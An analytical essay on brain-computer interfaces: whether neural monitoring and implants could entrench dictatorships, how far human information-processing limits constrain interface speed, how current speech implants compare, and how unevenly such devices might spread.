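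The model makes all democracies equally fragile, but the political scientist Adam Przeworski and his colleagues found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. It also leaves out war, and most dictatorships have no nuclear weapons to deter an invasion. Vietnam's army removed the Khmer Rouge in 1979, and implants in every Cambodian wouldn't have stopped it. States influence each other too, so dictatorships might fall in groups, as they did in 1989, or help each other survive. A country in which nobody can feel dissatisfied might stagnate until it could no longer maintain the implants. Finally, centuries are a long time for any technology to stay decisive, particularly when technology is changing as quickly as it is now.

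### Brain monitoring in use

Governments and employers already monitor brains, mostly with scalp sensors (electroencephalography, or EEG). Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, has done the most to document this. *Who Owns Your Brain Data?*, Bailey's review of her book on the subject, reports that China's state electricity company makes tens of thousands of workers wear helmets that detect fatigue and other mental states. SmartCap, an Australian company, sells similar equipment to mining, trucking and other firms and has more than 5,000 users.

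These devices measure broad conditions like drowsiness. This is useful when someone is about to repair a power line, but a manager can't use them to learn what the worker thinks of the Communist Party. Farahany worries about what future devices could reveal. She imagines an employee asking for a 10 percent raise while his earbuds show his boss that he was thrilled with 2 percent, and an employer detecting a union drive because the organisers' brain waves have synchronised. The first is fairly plausible, since strong emotion is among the easier things to detect. The second is much less plausible, because people's brain waves can also synchronise when they fix a transformer together, and an employer would probably learn more from a record of who eats lunch with whom.

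In 2019 pictures of pupils wearing the headbands at a primary school in China's Zhejiang province caused an outcry online, and the local authorities suspended the trial. Parents in an authoritarian country could evidently still object to this use of the technology, at least when the issue was their children and not the government.

Police use of brain recordings comes closer to Rafferty's fears. Investigators put an EEG cap on a suspect and show him details of the crime that only the culprit should know. If he recognises one, his brain typically produces a distinctive, involuntary response about a third of a second later. According to Farahany, prosecutors in the United Arab Emirates have apparently obtained murder convictions this way, and Indian police have used similar tests for years. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that nobody may be forced to take one.

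The test detects only recognition, which doesn't prove guilt. A witness would also recognise the murder weapon, as would someone who had seen it on the news. Suspects can also cheat. In 2004, the psychologist Peter Rosenfeld and colleagues taught volunteers to make small secret movements, such as wiggling a toe, when they saw irrelevant items, so that those items also produced a response. In one experiment this cut detection from 82 percent to 18 percent. Later versions of the test are harder to beat, but a regime's opponents might still learn how.

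### From recognition to disloyalty

Rafferty's argument depends on devices that can detect attitudes. The most impressive evidence Farahany cites is a 2023 study by Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas. They recorded volunteers' brain activity in a scanner and used a language model to reconstruct the gist of stories the volunteers heard or imagined. Each volunteer had first spent about 16 hours in the scanner listening to recordings. A decoder trained on one person barely worked on another, and volunteers could defeat the decoding by silently counting or naming animals.

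Some of these protections are already weakening. By 2025 Tang and Huth had cut the time needed to train their decoder on a new person to about an hour, and better AI will presumably help further. But an attitude is harder to decode than a sentence. A loyal official may think "the leader is a fool" because the idea frightens him, and a rebel may think the same words. To train a detector of disloyalty, a regime also needs examples of people whose real opinions it knows, and people in a dictatorship hide their opinions. The regime could start with attitudes that nobody hides, such as which football team they support, and hope that the method carries over to politics.

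Even a very good detector of dissent would make many mistakes if a government used it on everyone. Suppose one in a thousand of a country's 10 million adults is a serious dissident. A test that flags 95 percent of dissidents and 5 percent of loyal people would flag 9,500 dissidents and about 500,000 loyal citizens. Stalin's police accepted false accusations on this scale, but the accusations terrified many people who had supported the regime, and purging officers badly weakened the army.

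The same test works far better on a small group with a larger share of doubters. Suppose a ruling party has 200 candidates for senior posts, 20 of them closet sceptics. The test would catch 19 of the sceptics and wrongly flag 9 loyal candidates, whom the party could easily replace. Scanning officials, which Caplan mentions briefly, is therefore more worrying in practice than scanning everyone, as Rafferty envisions. It requires no implants, because ambitious officials would sit in a scanner for as many hours as the party liked, and refusing or counting silently would look suspicious. It also targets the people whose private doubts have mattered most. If the Politburo could have screened Mikhail Gorbachev this way in the 1970s, the Soviet Union might have lasted longer.

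### Implanting a population

Rafferty's argument that dictatorships could last forever depends on brain stimulation, and the evidence for that part is thin. He cites José Delgado, who in the 1960s stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to an electrode in its brain. Critics thought the current had only made the bull turn aside, without calming it. Rafferty also cites experiments from 2009 and 2012 in which stimulating particular brain cells made mice seek out or avoid a place. The experimenters had genetically altered those cells to respond to light, and the results fall far short of showing that stimulation could make people love a ruler.

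A treatment for depression comes closer to the mechanism Rafferty describes, in which a device reads a mental state and cancels it, though on a small scale. Farahany describes a woman whose doctors identified the pattern of brain activity that accompanied her worst symptoms, then implanted a device that interrupted the pattern each time it appeared. But the doctors had to work out the settings for her individually, with her help, and she desperately wanted the treatment to work.

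MacKellar, in *Cyborg Mind*, thinks full control of a human brain is unlikely, partly because lifting a patient's mood doesn't change her capacity to make her own decisions. But a ruler doesn't have to control people's decisions if he can make most of them too listless to go to a demonstration, and causing apathy is probably much easier than causing devotion. Causing pain is easier still, though without accurate decoding he would also hurt loyal people and give them a reason to rebel.

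The government would also have to get the devices into people's heads. To implant 50 million adults in ten years, it would need about 1,700 surgical robots, each operating on ten people a day for 300 days a year. That would be expensive, but a rich country could do it. Getting people to submit to brain surgery would probably be harder, because the implants couldn't make them obedient until after the operation. A regime that could force surgery on tens of millions of people would already have extraordinary control over them, so implants could help it to last but wouldn't explain how it became so strong.

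In Rafferty's more plausible route, people buy the devices themselves, for work or entertainment, and the government later takes control of the devices. In the forum post, he counted control of about a fifth of the population as enough to qualify. This route depends on whether healthy people would want implants that stimulate the brain, and on who can alter the software. People who distrusted the government would also be the least likely to buy an implant.

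Soldiers might also be given interfaces, since they have less freedom to refuse. Erler and Müller report that the American and Chinese militaries are considering interfaces for silent communication and faster decisions, and that more ambitious proposals include dulling soldiers' pain and regulating their fear. Regulating fear could be risky for a dictator, because fear of punishment helps stop officers from attempting a coup.

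### Who holds the controls

The technicians who run the system decide which brain patterns count as disloyal, and whoever commands them could have the dictator's rivals arrested or make the palace guard fond of a new leader. Rafferty expects that regimes would implant party officials as well as ordinary people, but someone must then control the officials' implants, and at least one person will always be unmonitored. Shulman's ruler has the same weakness with his loyal copies. The dictator will also die, and his heir may switch the system off. Rafferty mentions implanting the heir, but then someone would have to control the people who adjust the heir's device.

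A dictator could instead give control to an AI, which wouldn't die or envy foreigners, and instruct it to keep pursuing his aims after his death. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* describes this as a solution to the succession problem, and suggests that most and possibly all plausible routes to permanent totalitarianism involve advanced AI. It puts the risk over the next century at about 0.3 percent, based on a 25 percent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 percent chance that somebody tries, and a 5 percent chance that they succeed. These figures are guesses as much as Rafferty's are. But a ruler whose AI could reliably run the police and the army without him would have little need for his subjects' loyalty.

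AI may also make reading brains unnecessary for most purposes. A language model can go through everything a person writes in a day for pennies, and cameras and phones show whom she meets. Much of this surveillance already exists, and none of it requires surgery or anyone's cooperation. To stay in power, a government mainly has to stop its opponents from acting together, and people can't organise a strike without communicating.

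Surveillance of behaviour misses people who hide their anger. In November 2022, protests against Covid lockdowns broke out in cities across China, one of the most heavily monitored countries in the world. Police used phone data to track protesters afterwards, but the government abandoned the lockdowns within weeks. With better knowledge of private opinion, it might have recognised the discontent sooner.

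Knowing about discontent isn't always enough to keep a regime in power, though. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and roughly twice as many informers in a country of 16 million, and it told the leadership in 1989 that people were unhappy. The regime fell anyway, because Gorbachev wouldn't send troops to save it and its commanders in Leipzig didn't order their men to fire on the crowd. Reading minds wouldn't have changed those decisions. Controlling the commanders' minds might have saved the regime, but so might armed robots that obeyed the party leader.

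### Possible defences

Rafferty doubts that democracies could keep brain interfaces away from dictators. Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling enriched uranium, but interfaces need no rare material, and anyone can take apart a consumer product to see how it works. He considers several other defences but isn't confident in any of them.

Countries could ban interfaces for non-medical use or make them socially unacceptable, as treaties have done with landmines and chemical weapons. Rafferty thinks stigma might work better than law, but that both could fail in a crisis. A ban in democracies would stop citizens from buying devices that a later government could take over, but it would do little for people who already live under a dictator.

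Companies could instead develop very good headsets that read the brain without surgery, so that fewer people would want implants. Rafferty admits that this might only make people want implants more. It would also make stimulation rarer by making brain reading more common, which is worthwhile only if stimulation is more dangerous than the scanning of officials.

Rafferty's last suggestions are to disable the implants from outside. An electromagnetic pulse can destroy electronics over a wide area, and he argues that people can't protect their implants from one, because a shielded cage is too bulky to wear and would block the device's signals. But small devices with short wires pick up little of a pulse's energy, so a pulse might cut power to hospitals and leave the implants working. Hacking is more precise. *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) warns that intruders might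 break into a wireless implant and spread to others in the same person. A dissident group could use such a flaw to free people, but engineers can't ensure that only liberators will find it, and another country's secret police could use it too.

More recent writers have turned to law and regulation. Farahany proposes a right to cognitive liberty, which Bailey describes as letting people monitor and alter their own brains but not trespass on anyone else's. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) points out that lawmakers can't simply ban decoding mental states, because many devices must detect intentions or emotions to work. It also warns that brain data from whole populations could expose particular groups to misuse, not just individuals. A government with enough of this data might learn which patterns of brain activity tend to accompany dissent, and apply that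 knowledge to people who had never given it any data.

Carter (2026), in *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap*, treats human thought as something states will compete over. In her account, the United States leaves the spread of interfaces to the market, while China combines them with AI under state direction. Her test case is Singapore, which has capable regulators for both computer security and medicine. She finds it still vulnerable where the two overlap, because it doesn't classify the mind as infrastructure that needs protection from attack. Classifying it that way would help against hackers and foreign governments, but it would also give the state a reason to monitor every implant in the country.

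## How much ability a brain interface can add

Most predictions about augmented people assume that an interface would make its user far more capable than everyone else. If implants worked only about as well as a good keyboard, they would give their users neither the ability nor the right to rule. Elon Musk expects a large advantage because he thinks that the body holds the mind back and that people need a faster connection to keep pace with AI. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said in 2018. "It's just too slow" (quoted in Zheng and Meister, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, 2024).

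Musk calls this a bandwidth problem. Bandwidth is the rate at which information passes between brain and machine, but people use the word in two ways. It can refer to raw signal, which is all the electrical activity that electrodes pick up, or to usable meaning, such as the words somebody wanted to say. The raw signal can be much larger, just as a microphone in a crowded restaurant records far more data than a transcript of one conversation contains. Musk's argument holds only if people have much more usable meaning in their heads than they can express by speaking or using their hands. Otherwise, most of a faster connection's capacity will go unused.

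### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, estimate that people act on only about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something and another tries to identify it by asking up to twenty yes-or-no questions. Twenty answers can pick out one item among about a million (2^20), so if the guesser usually wins, the first player has chosen from about a million possibilities, which is 20 bits of information. She made that choice in a few seconds, a rate of 10 bits a second or less.

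To measure other activities, Zheng and Meister ask how many different things a person could do in the next second, counting only differences that matter to the task. An expert typist copies about 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters a word. How hard she hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. English is also predictable. After "Quick, think of a numb", for example, the next letters are easy to guess, so they add almost no information. On average, each character carries about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister told The Transmitter that she could type roughly 1,000 (about 2^10) different strings in the next second.

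Blindfolded Rubik's cube contests provide some evidence against a reply Musk could make, that the typist's fingers are slowing her down. The contests separate taking in information from moving, because the competitor studies a scrambled cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so memorising one means absorbing about 65 bits. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds, absorbing roughly 12 bits a second. Competitors tend to spend about as long looking as turning. If their hands were the main constraint, looking should take much less time than turning.

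Ten is a rough figure. Zheng and Meister's examples range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects. They put English speech at 13, but they also list a study of 17 languages that found 39. That study's estimate is based on predicting each syllable only from the one before, while a listener who follows the whole sentence can predict much better and so learns less from each syllable. Even 50 is tiny compared with the roughly one billion bits a second that the senses take in. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of a brain interface, because they predict that he would communicate with his computer at about 10 bits a second however many electrodes he had.

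### Whether the limit would hold

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks, but said the rate could be much higher if it included unconscious processes like walking, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Describing a person's posture with 14 joints, ten positions for each and ten updates a second takes about 465 bits a second, which supports his point. The higher rate matters a great deal for controlling a robotic body, but much less for who rules, because moving better doesn't help a minister govern.

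The sum comes from Matt Angle, whose company Paradromics makes implants, so he has a commercial reason to defend fast ones. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he accepts that people act on 10 to 50 bits a second but points out that an implant has to record far more than it sends, just as a speed camera needs a detailed photograph to read a short number plate.

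Angle also says that people care about more than results. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture requires a one-bit response. A paralysed player could say "left" to a robot and get the same score, but would miss everything that makes the game fun. This is a good reason to build better implants for people who want to see or move again, but it doesn't support Musk's case. Angle concedes that if only performance on tasks mattered, existing implants would already be fast enough for people to abandon their bodies and deal with the world by chat.

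Musk's defenders can still object that all these measurements depend on behaviour and would miss unexpressed thoughts. Zheng and Meister think the feeling of a much richer inner life is an illusion. A person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it feels as if she could have them all at once, but they come one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why people can't think 1,000 thoughts in parallel. An implant that made this possible would give its user an enormous advantage, but it would have to change how she thinks, not just how she communicates. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador said in the same article that neural engineering may never be able to get around the limit.

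A brain interface may still bring some improvement below that limit. By Zheng and Meister's figures, people read at 28 to 45 bits a second and type at about 10, so a better way of getting words out might make them three or four times as fast. The gain would probably be smaller, because composing a sentence is harder than understanding one. In 2024, however, Musk expected Neuralink to beat the existing record by orders of magnitude, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.

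Bits measure how many options a choice rules out, not how much the choice matters. A president who decides whether to launch a missile conveys one bit. Powerful people mostly say yes or no to proposals that others have prepared. They are limited by how well they know which answer to give, since even a very slow connection could carry the answer itself.

### From electrodes to words a person means

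A better implant also won't necessarily make its user much faster. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, the biomedical engineer Jiang (2026) explains why by distinguishing how much an implant can record, which brain states software can decode from the recording, and what the person can confirm and express.

A brain implant could send more information without expressing its user better. If a dinner host asks a guest with an implant about the soup, the electrodes might record thousands of signals, from which the software works out that she is preparing to say both "disgusting" and "unusual". She says "unusual". An implant that sent both words would have a higher bandwidth by one measure, but she probably wouldn't want it.

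A company can therefore report a very high rate without anybody expressing anything. Paradromics gives a benchmark of more than 200 bits a second for its device, about 15 times the rate of speech. The researchers got this figure by playing sounds to sheep and working out from recordings of their brain activity which sounds they had heard. The test shows that the hardware captures detailed signals, but it doesn't measure how fast a person could express something through the device.

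Jiang expects large gains at first, because an implant can bypass damaged nerves and software can correct errors or guess the end of a sentence. After that, the user's own pace matters more and more, since she has to form the next thought and approve the words for it.

Neuralink's cursor results fit this prediction. The company measures speed with a game in which the user clicks squares on a grid as they light up. On a grid of about 1,000 squares, each correct click counts for about 10 bits. Noland Arbaugh, the company's first user, reached 9.51 bits a second with only 15 percent of his electrodes working, according to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* on the fan site ElonX. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that a later user called Nick got slightly above 10 in his first week, and gives 8 to 10 as the normal range for a healthy person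 with a mouse. If electrodes were the main constraint, Arbaugh should have been much slower. However, he had practised for over four months, and two people are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

Jiang's evolutionary argument is weaker. Mammal brains vary several thousandfold in volume, but their electrical rhythms run at similar speeds, perhaps because the brain has to keep time with muscles that haven't changed much. Jiang infers that the brain never evolved the timing it would need to produce intentions far faster than the body can move. But people read faster than they talk, even though the brain didn't evolve for reading.

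A user could also go faster by letting the software send its best guess unchecked, as executives sign letters they haven't read. More words would go out in her name, but she would have chosen fewer of them. By contrast, Casey Harrell, who lost most of his speech to the motor neurone disease ALS, uses an implant from the University of California, Davis, that lets him rate the accuracy of each statement and correct it with a cursor, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*. Making corrections takes time but keeps him in charge of what he says.

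### Uploading skills and facts

An implant might instead add ability by putting something into the brain, but Jiang argues that it couldn't install a physical skill like piano playing. If engineers copied a concert pianist's brain activity into a beginner's brain, the pattern would suit the pianist's hands, muscles and sense of touch, not the beginner's. The beginner would still have to practise until her brain, fingers and ears worked together, although stimulation might give her better feedback and shorten the practice.

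This is convincing, but it covers the skills that matter least for power. Governing doesn't require good balance or piano skills, and a ruler can hire people who have them. Knowledge of law, finance or an opponent's plans would be far more useful, but Jiang deliberately leaves open whether an implant could write facts and concepts into a brain.

Some experiments have improved memory. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded epilepsy patients' brain activity when they successfully remembered pictures, then stimulated their brains with similar patterns. The patients' memory scores improved by about a third, but many people with epilepsy have poor memories to begin with. The stimulation also helped them remember only pictures they had looked at, which is far from supplying knowledge of a subject, such as law, that they had never studied. Even if an implant could supply facts, its user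 would be competing with people who can look them up in seconds.

### What implants achieve now

The fastest implants for communication decode speech. The user tries to talk, electrodes pick up the brain activity that would normally control the lips and tongue, and software turns it into text or a synthetic voice. Language models help with the decoding. In Harrell's early system, software generated the 100 most likely sentences and a language model helped rank them, as *A Lost Voice Regained* explains.

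Neuralink's newest figures come from the company's own post of October 28, 2026, about VOICE, its trial for people who have lost the ability to communicate. One participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use. The system chose from a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got 5.8 percent of the participant's words wrong. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) traces the numbers to that post and adds that the trial's lead researcher presented data at a conference on ALS. The trial plans to recruit about six people. Quintet's *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (2026) reports that it had at least three by September.

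老孙去也 (2026) notes in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* that Neuralink hasn't said whether 75 is a peak or an average, or whether the participant was repeating set sentences. Repeating sentences is easier than conversation because the speaker doesn't have to think of what to say. Results from the first week also can't show whether the signal will last.

We can compare these speeds with Zheng and Meister's estimate by counting six characters a word, including the space, and about one bit a character. At 75 words a minute, that gives 75 × 6 × 1 = 450 bits a minute, or 7.5 bits a second. Ordinary speech, at 150 words a minute, carries about 15 bits a second. The table applies the same calculation to other results and ignores errors, which reduce the true rates somewhat.

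| Method | People behind the figure | Words a minute | Words wrong | Vocabulary | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford speech implant, 2023 | 1 | 62 | 23.8% | 125,000 | 6.2 |
| UC San Francisco speech implant, 2023 | 1 | 78 | 25% | 1,024 | 7.8 |
| UC Davis speech implant, 2024 | 1 | 31.6 | 2.5% | 125,000 | 3.2 |
| BrainGate typing implant, 2026 | Faster of 2 | 22 | 1.6% | Types letters | 2.2 |
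| Neuralink typing implant, 2026 | Fastest users | 40 | Not given | Types letters | 4.0 |
| Neuralink speech implant, 2026 | 1 | 75 | 5.8% | 125,000 | 7.5 |
| Expert typist | | 120 | | | 12 |
| Ordinary speech | | 150 | | | 15 |

Speed alone is a poor guide to which implant is best. The San Francisco device was slightly faster than Neuralink's, but its vocabulary was only about a thousand words, and a quarter of the words it produced were wrong. Stanford's device had the same size of vocabulary as Neuralink's but four times the error rate. The BrainGate typing implant is slow but very accurate. Its users attempt finger movements on an imaginary keyboard, and they needed as few as 30 sentences to calibrate it, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are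 paralyzed to type using their thoughts* compares its speed to texting.

Harrell's results are probably the most impressive for everyday life. Over 19 months he used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced more than 180,000 sentences. 老孙去也 reports that family members learned to connect it, so researchers no longer had to visit each time. The implant was 99.2 percent accurate, but only on sentences that the researchers had given him. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also works full time. In September 2026, Paradromics announced in *Paradromics Achieves Real-Time Speech* that its first user had also moved beyond set sentences, answering open-ended questions and talking to her grandchildren on the phone.

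Chinese programmes are ahead in getting a device approved, but they have published less about speed. The Neuracle implant controls a robotic glove, so its speed isn't measured in words a minute. In 2025 researchers in Shanghai decoded Mandarin from one volunteer's brain in real time, identifying the right syllable out of 394 about 71 percent of the time. English results can't simply be applied to Mandarin, because tone changes a syllable's meaning. 江流川 (2026), summarising 老孙去也's article, says that China still needs public, repeatable data and its own way of evaluating speech implants in Chinese.

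These devices can transform the life of somebody who can't speak, but all of them are slower than talking. Neuralink's stated goal for VOICE is 140 words a minute, or 14 bits a second. If Neuralink meets that goal, VOICE users will communicate about as fast as people without implants.

### An implant against a team of AI agents

AI agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and healthy people can already direct them by talking or typing. A person with an implant is therefore competing with people who can direct the same AI through a microphone.

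If an agent works for eight hours on a one-minute instruction, an interface that sent the instruction instantly would save one minute out of 481. Musk's argument is more plausible for somebody who directs many agents, because her attention becomes the scarce resource. Suppose she gives each agent a 150-word instruction and later reads its 1,000-word report at 250 words a minute. If she speaks her instructions, each job takes her one minute to assign and four to check, so she can handle 96 in an eight-hour day. With an implant that sends 75 words a minute, she can handle 80, and with one that sends instructions instantly, she can handle 120.

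A perfect implant would give its user a useful 25 percent advantage, but a rival without one could roughly double his output by hiring an assistant.

Shorter reports would make the implant more valuable. If another agent cut each report to 200 words, the talker could handle about 267 jobs a day and the user of the perfect implant 600. This is probably the best case for Musk's argument, because the less time people spend checking AI, the more it matters how fast they can give orders. But a manager who spends 48 seconds on each of 600 reports has little control over the jobs. She could instead shorten her instructions by letting an agent that knows her habits fill in the details, which would help the talker at least as much.

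Implants fall further short of natural ability when they send information to a person than when they read it from one. A healthy reader can read a page in about two minutes, while the visual implants now in trials produce scattered points of light. No device delivers an AI's answer as a finished thought. Better AI will improve decoders, but it will also improve the AI agents that people can use without surgery.

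Some healthy people might want an implant for reasons other than speed. A negotiator could consult an AI without the other side noticing, and a soldier could communicate silently while using both hands. These advantages are real but narrow, and an earpiece or smart glasses might provide much of the same benefit. A pilot might gain a little if the aircraft responded before her muscles moved, but an autonomous aircraft would avoid the delay of human reactions entirely.

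### What would show an advantage for healthy users

Current trials can't show how much ability a brain interface could add to a healthy person, and their designers didn't intend them to. The VOICE trial admits only people with severe speech impairment who also have limited use of their arms, according to TrialX's *VOICE*. Its main outcome is the number of medical problems in the first year, and FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists its completion date as October 2028. Even an excellent result wouldn't show whether the implant improves on normal speech.

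Erler and Müller point out that healthy people can't move a cursor by thought, so a patient's implant is already partly an enhancement. But a new ability, such as typing with one's toes, isn't necessarily an advantage.

Researchers could learn a lot without operating on anyone healthy, because some people with spinal injuries have implants and can still talk, including Arbaugh and one of BrainGate's two typists. Each could direct the same AI agents by voice on some days, by implant on others, and by both at once on the rest, in random order. Judges would grade the finished work without knowing which method was used. If Zheng and Meister are right, using both would add little, because the user can still pursue only one train of thought. If these volunteers got much more done with both than with their voices alone, that would be the first good evidence for Musk's view.

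A separate experiment could test whether stimulation helps people learn facts faster than reading does, and whether they can still use those facts a month later. Both experiments would need to run for a year or more, because implant signals can fade and the software needs recalibrating. For healthy users, the comparison group should also get as much money to spend on AI as the operation costs, since a company or an army would have to choose between the two.

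## Who would get augmented, and how soon others would follow

Ray Kurzweil answers the fear that only the rich will be augmented by arguing that a new technology is expensive while it works badly, and that almost everyone can afford it by the time it works well. In *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (Ting and Kurzweil, 2014), an exchange of letters with the medical researcher Joseph Ting, his main example is the mobile phone. Fifteen years earlier only wealthy people could afford one, and by 2014 there were about six billion. If implants followed the same path, the rich would mostly pay to test early versions that worked badly, and an augmented elite would have only a few years' lead.

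### Phones, cochlear implants and chatbots

Mobile phones have spread about as well as Kurzweil says. US regulators approved the first handheld model in 1983, and it cost $3,995. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU (2026), estimates that 84 percent of people aged ten and over now own a mobile phone, including 57 percent in low-income countries. A farmer in Malawi can call markets from her field to check the price of maize, which even the rich could not do there in 1980.

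Ting replied that the best phones and the cheap ones would both improve, so the difference in quality would remain. Twelve years later, the ITU's figures mostly support him. 5G networks reach 86 percent of people in high-income countries and 4 percent in low-income ones. The average mobile subscription uses 20 gigabytes of data a month in high-income countries and 3.4 in low-income ones. Only 32 percent of people in low-income countries use the internet.

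Cochlear implants are a better guide to what happens when a device requires surgery. US regulators approved the first one in 1984, a year after the phone. By 2019, only about 2.5 percent of profoundly deaf people worldwide had one, according to *Trends in Adult Cochlear Implant Access and Uptake Across Ten Years* (D'Haese, Van de Heyning and colleagues, 2026). The lead author works for an implant maker, which has a commercial interest in wider use, and some of the data came from internet searches. But the true figure may well be lower, because the calculation counts each device as a separate person and many people have two. In low-income countries, fewer than 1 percent of suitable patients get an implant, according to *Equitable access to cochlear implants* (Suazo-Díaz, Aedo-Sanchez and colleagues, 2025).

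Price is one reason. After four decades, an American without insurance still pays $40,000 to $60,000, and some families travel to India, where the device and the trip together cost $21,000 to $30,000. After the operation, users need training to make sense of what they hear, and *Integrating Computational Modelling into the Ecosystem of Cochlear Implantation* describes keeping the device going as a lifelong commitment of time and money. A donated implant will do much less good in a country with hardly any audiologists. Surgery may also be riskier in poorer places. *Complications of Cochlear Implant Surgery in Low‐ and Middle‐Income Countries*, a review of 30 studies, found higher average complication rates in the poorer of the two groups of countries it compared. Facial nerve injuries were the most prominent problem there, perhaps because surgeons less often monitor the nerve during operations.

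Cost isn't the only reason people go without implants, though. Even in most rich countries, no more than a fifth of profoundly deaf people have one. D'Haese and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of six developed countries in which fewer than 10 percent of eligible adults had an implant, whether insurers or the government paid. Some adults fear the surgery, and many doctors don't know whom to refer. By contrast, about 75 percent of people with the most severe hearing loss use hearing aids, which need no operation. Hearing aids are also cheaper, but surgery probably explains much of the difference.

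AI tools have spread faster than either. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by early 2026, 15.4 percent of working-age people in the Global South were using generative AI, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). Mobile phones took about twenty years to become that common in poor countries. But the share in the Global North was 27.5 percent, and the gap had grown to 12.1 percentage points from 10.6 in the second half of 2025, the figure in Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). The levels are uncertain, since the World Bank's *Making AI work* counts over three billion monthly users, far more than Microsoft does. The growth in the gap is easier to trust because both figures come from Microsoft's own series.

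Use of AI tools depends on more than income. In the United Arab Emirates 70.1 percent of working-age people use them, against 31.3 percent in the United States, where most of the leading models are made. Within rich countries, large firms are more than twice as likely to use AI as the average firm, according to OECD figures in Gibson (2026), *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations*. In poorer countries, people may lack electricity or a decent internet connection. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists these problems alongside weak skills and institutions.

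| | First available | Richer countries | Poorer countries | What a new user needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone | 1983 | Over 95% of people aged ten and over | 57% | A handset and a signal |
| Cochlear implant | 1984 | At most 20% of profoundly deaf people in most countries | Under 1% of suitable patients | An operation, training and lifelong upkeep |
| Generative AI | 2022 | 27.5% of working-age people | 15.4% | A phone or computer and the internet |

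The rows measure different things, so only the broad pattern matters. Factories can make a billion phones, and a new owner can learn to use one in an afternoon without professional help. An implant requires surgeons and therapists, whose fees don't fall by 50 percent every year. Musk said in 2020 that he wanted the total price, including surgery, to fall to a few thousand dollars. Neuralink's surgical robot might help with that, but it still can't recalibrate a decoder or treat an infection six months later.

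Insurers and health services pay for cochlear implants because deafness is a medical condition. A healthy person who wants to think faster has no diagnosis, so she would probably have to pay for everything herself, including the operation to replace a failed device. The first healthy users would therefore tend to be rich or have an employer or army that would pay. Headsets and smart glasses would spread much more like phones.

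### Why falling prices need not close the gap

If implants became cheap, poorer people would get better devices every year, but so would everyone else. If the best device doubles in power every *D* years and poorer users get each model *L* years late, their devices always have 2^(−*L*/*D*) times the power of the best device.

If augmentations double in capability every three years and poorer users get them six years after the leaders, poorer users stay two doublings behind, at a quarter of the leaders' level. If capability doubles only every twelve years, they stay at about 70 percent.

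| Best device doubles every | 3-year lag | 6-year lag | 12-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 3 years | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 12 years | 84% | 71% | 50% |

This calculation doesn't include the price of any particular model. The gap narrows only if progress slows or the lag shortens, so the rapid progress that Kurzweil finds reassuring widens the gap for any given lag.

In 2005 Kurzweil thought a technology took about ten years to spread from the rich to nearly everyone, and he expected this lag to fall to two or three years within two decades because technological change in general was speeding up. But if the lag and the time a technology takes to double in capability both halve, poorer users are still the same number of doublings behind.

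A more basic problem with relying on falling prices is that they don't narrow the relative gap between buyers who keep spending in the same proportions. Suppose the price of computing halves every year, and a bank spends a thousand times as much on it as a farmer does. After ten years the farmer can afford what the bank has now, because ten halvings divide the price by 1,024. But by then the bank has about a thousand times more than it has now, so the farmer still has a thousandth of the bank's computing power.

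Phones have largely escaped this problem because money can't buy a phone a thousand times better than an ordinary one. A billionaire and a nurse may well carry the same model. Implants could also be the same for everyone if one factory makes them all. The AI connected to them probably wouldn't be, because a rich user can pay for more agents or a better model. The best chatbot subscriptions have cost $200 a month, and a year of that is more than twice the average annual income in the countries the World Bank classes as low-income. VentureBeat's *Rich people will be thousands of times smarter than poor people* imagines a reasonably well-off person making his brain 50 times more powerful while plutocrats make theirs 1,000 times more powerful.

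That headline depends on the assumption that a thousand times the computing power makes someone a thousand times smarter, which is very doubtful. Perhaps each doubling adds about the same amount of ability. Suppose a person starts at 100 points and gains 10 with every doubling. After ten doublings, the leader has 200 points, and someone two doublings behind has 180, or 90 percent as many. After fifty, the follower has 97 percent as many. The gap in ability could then become trivial even though the leader still has four times the computing power. But the value of ability depends partly on how it compares with other people's, and a small lead can be enough when the winner takes everything. Traders, for example, pay millions to receive prices a fraction of a second early.

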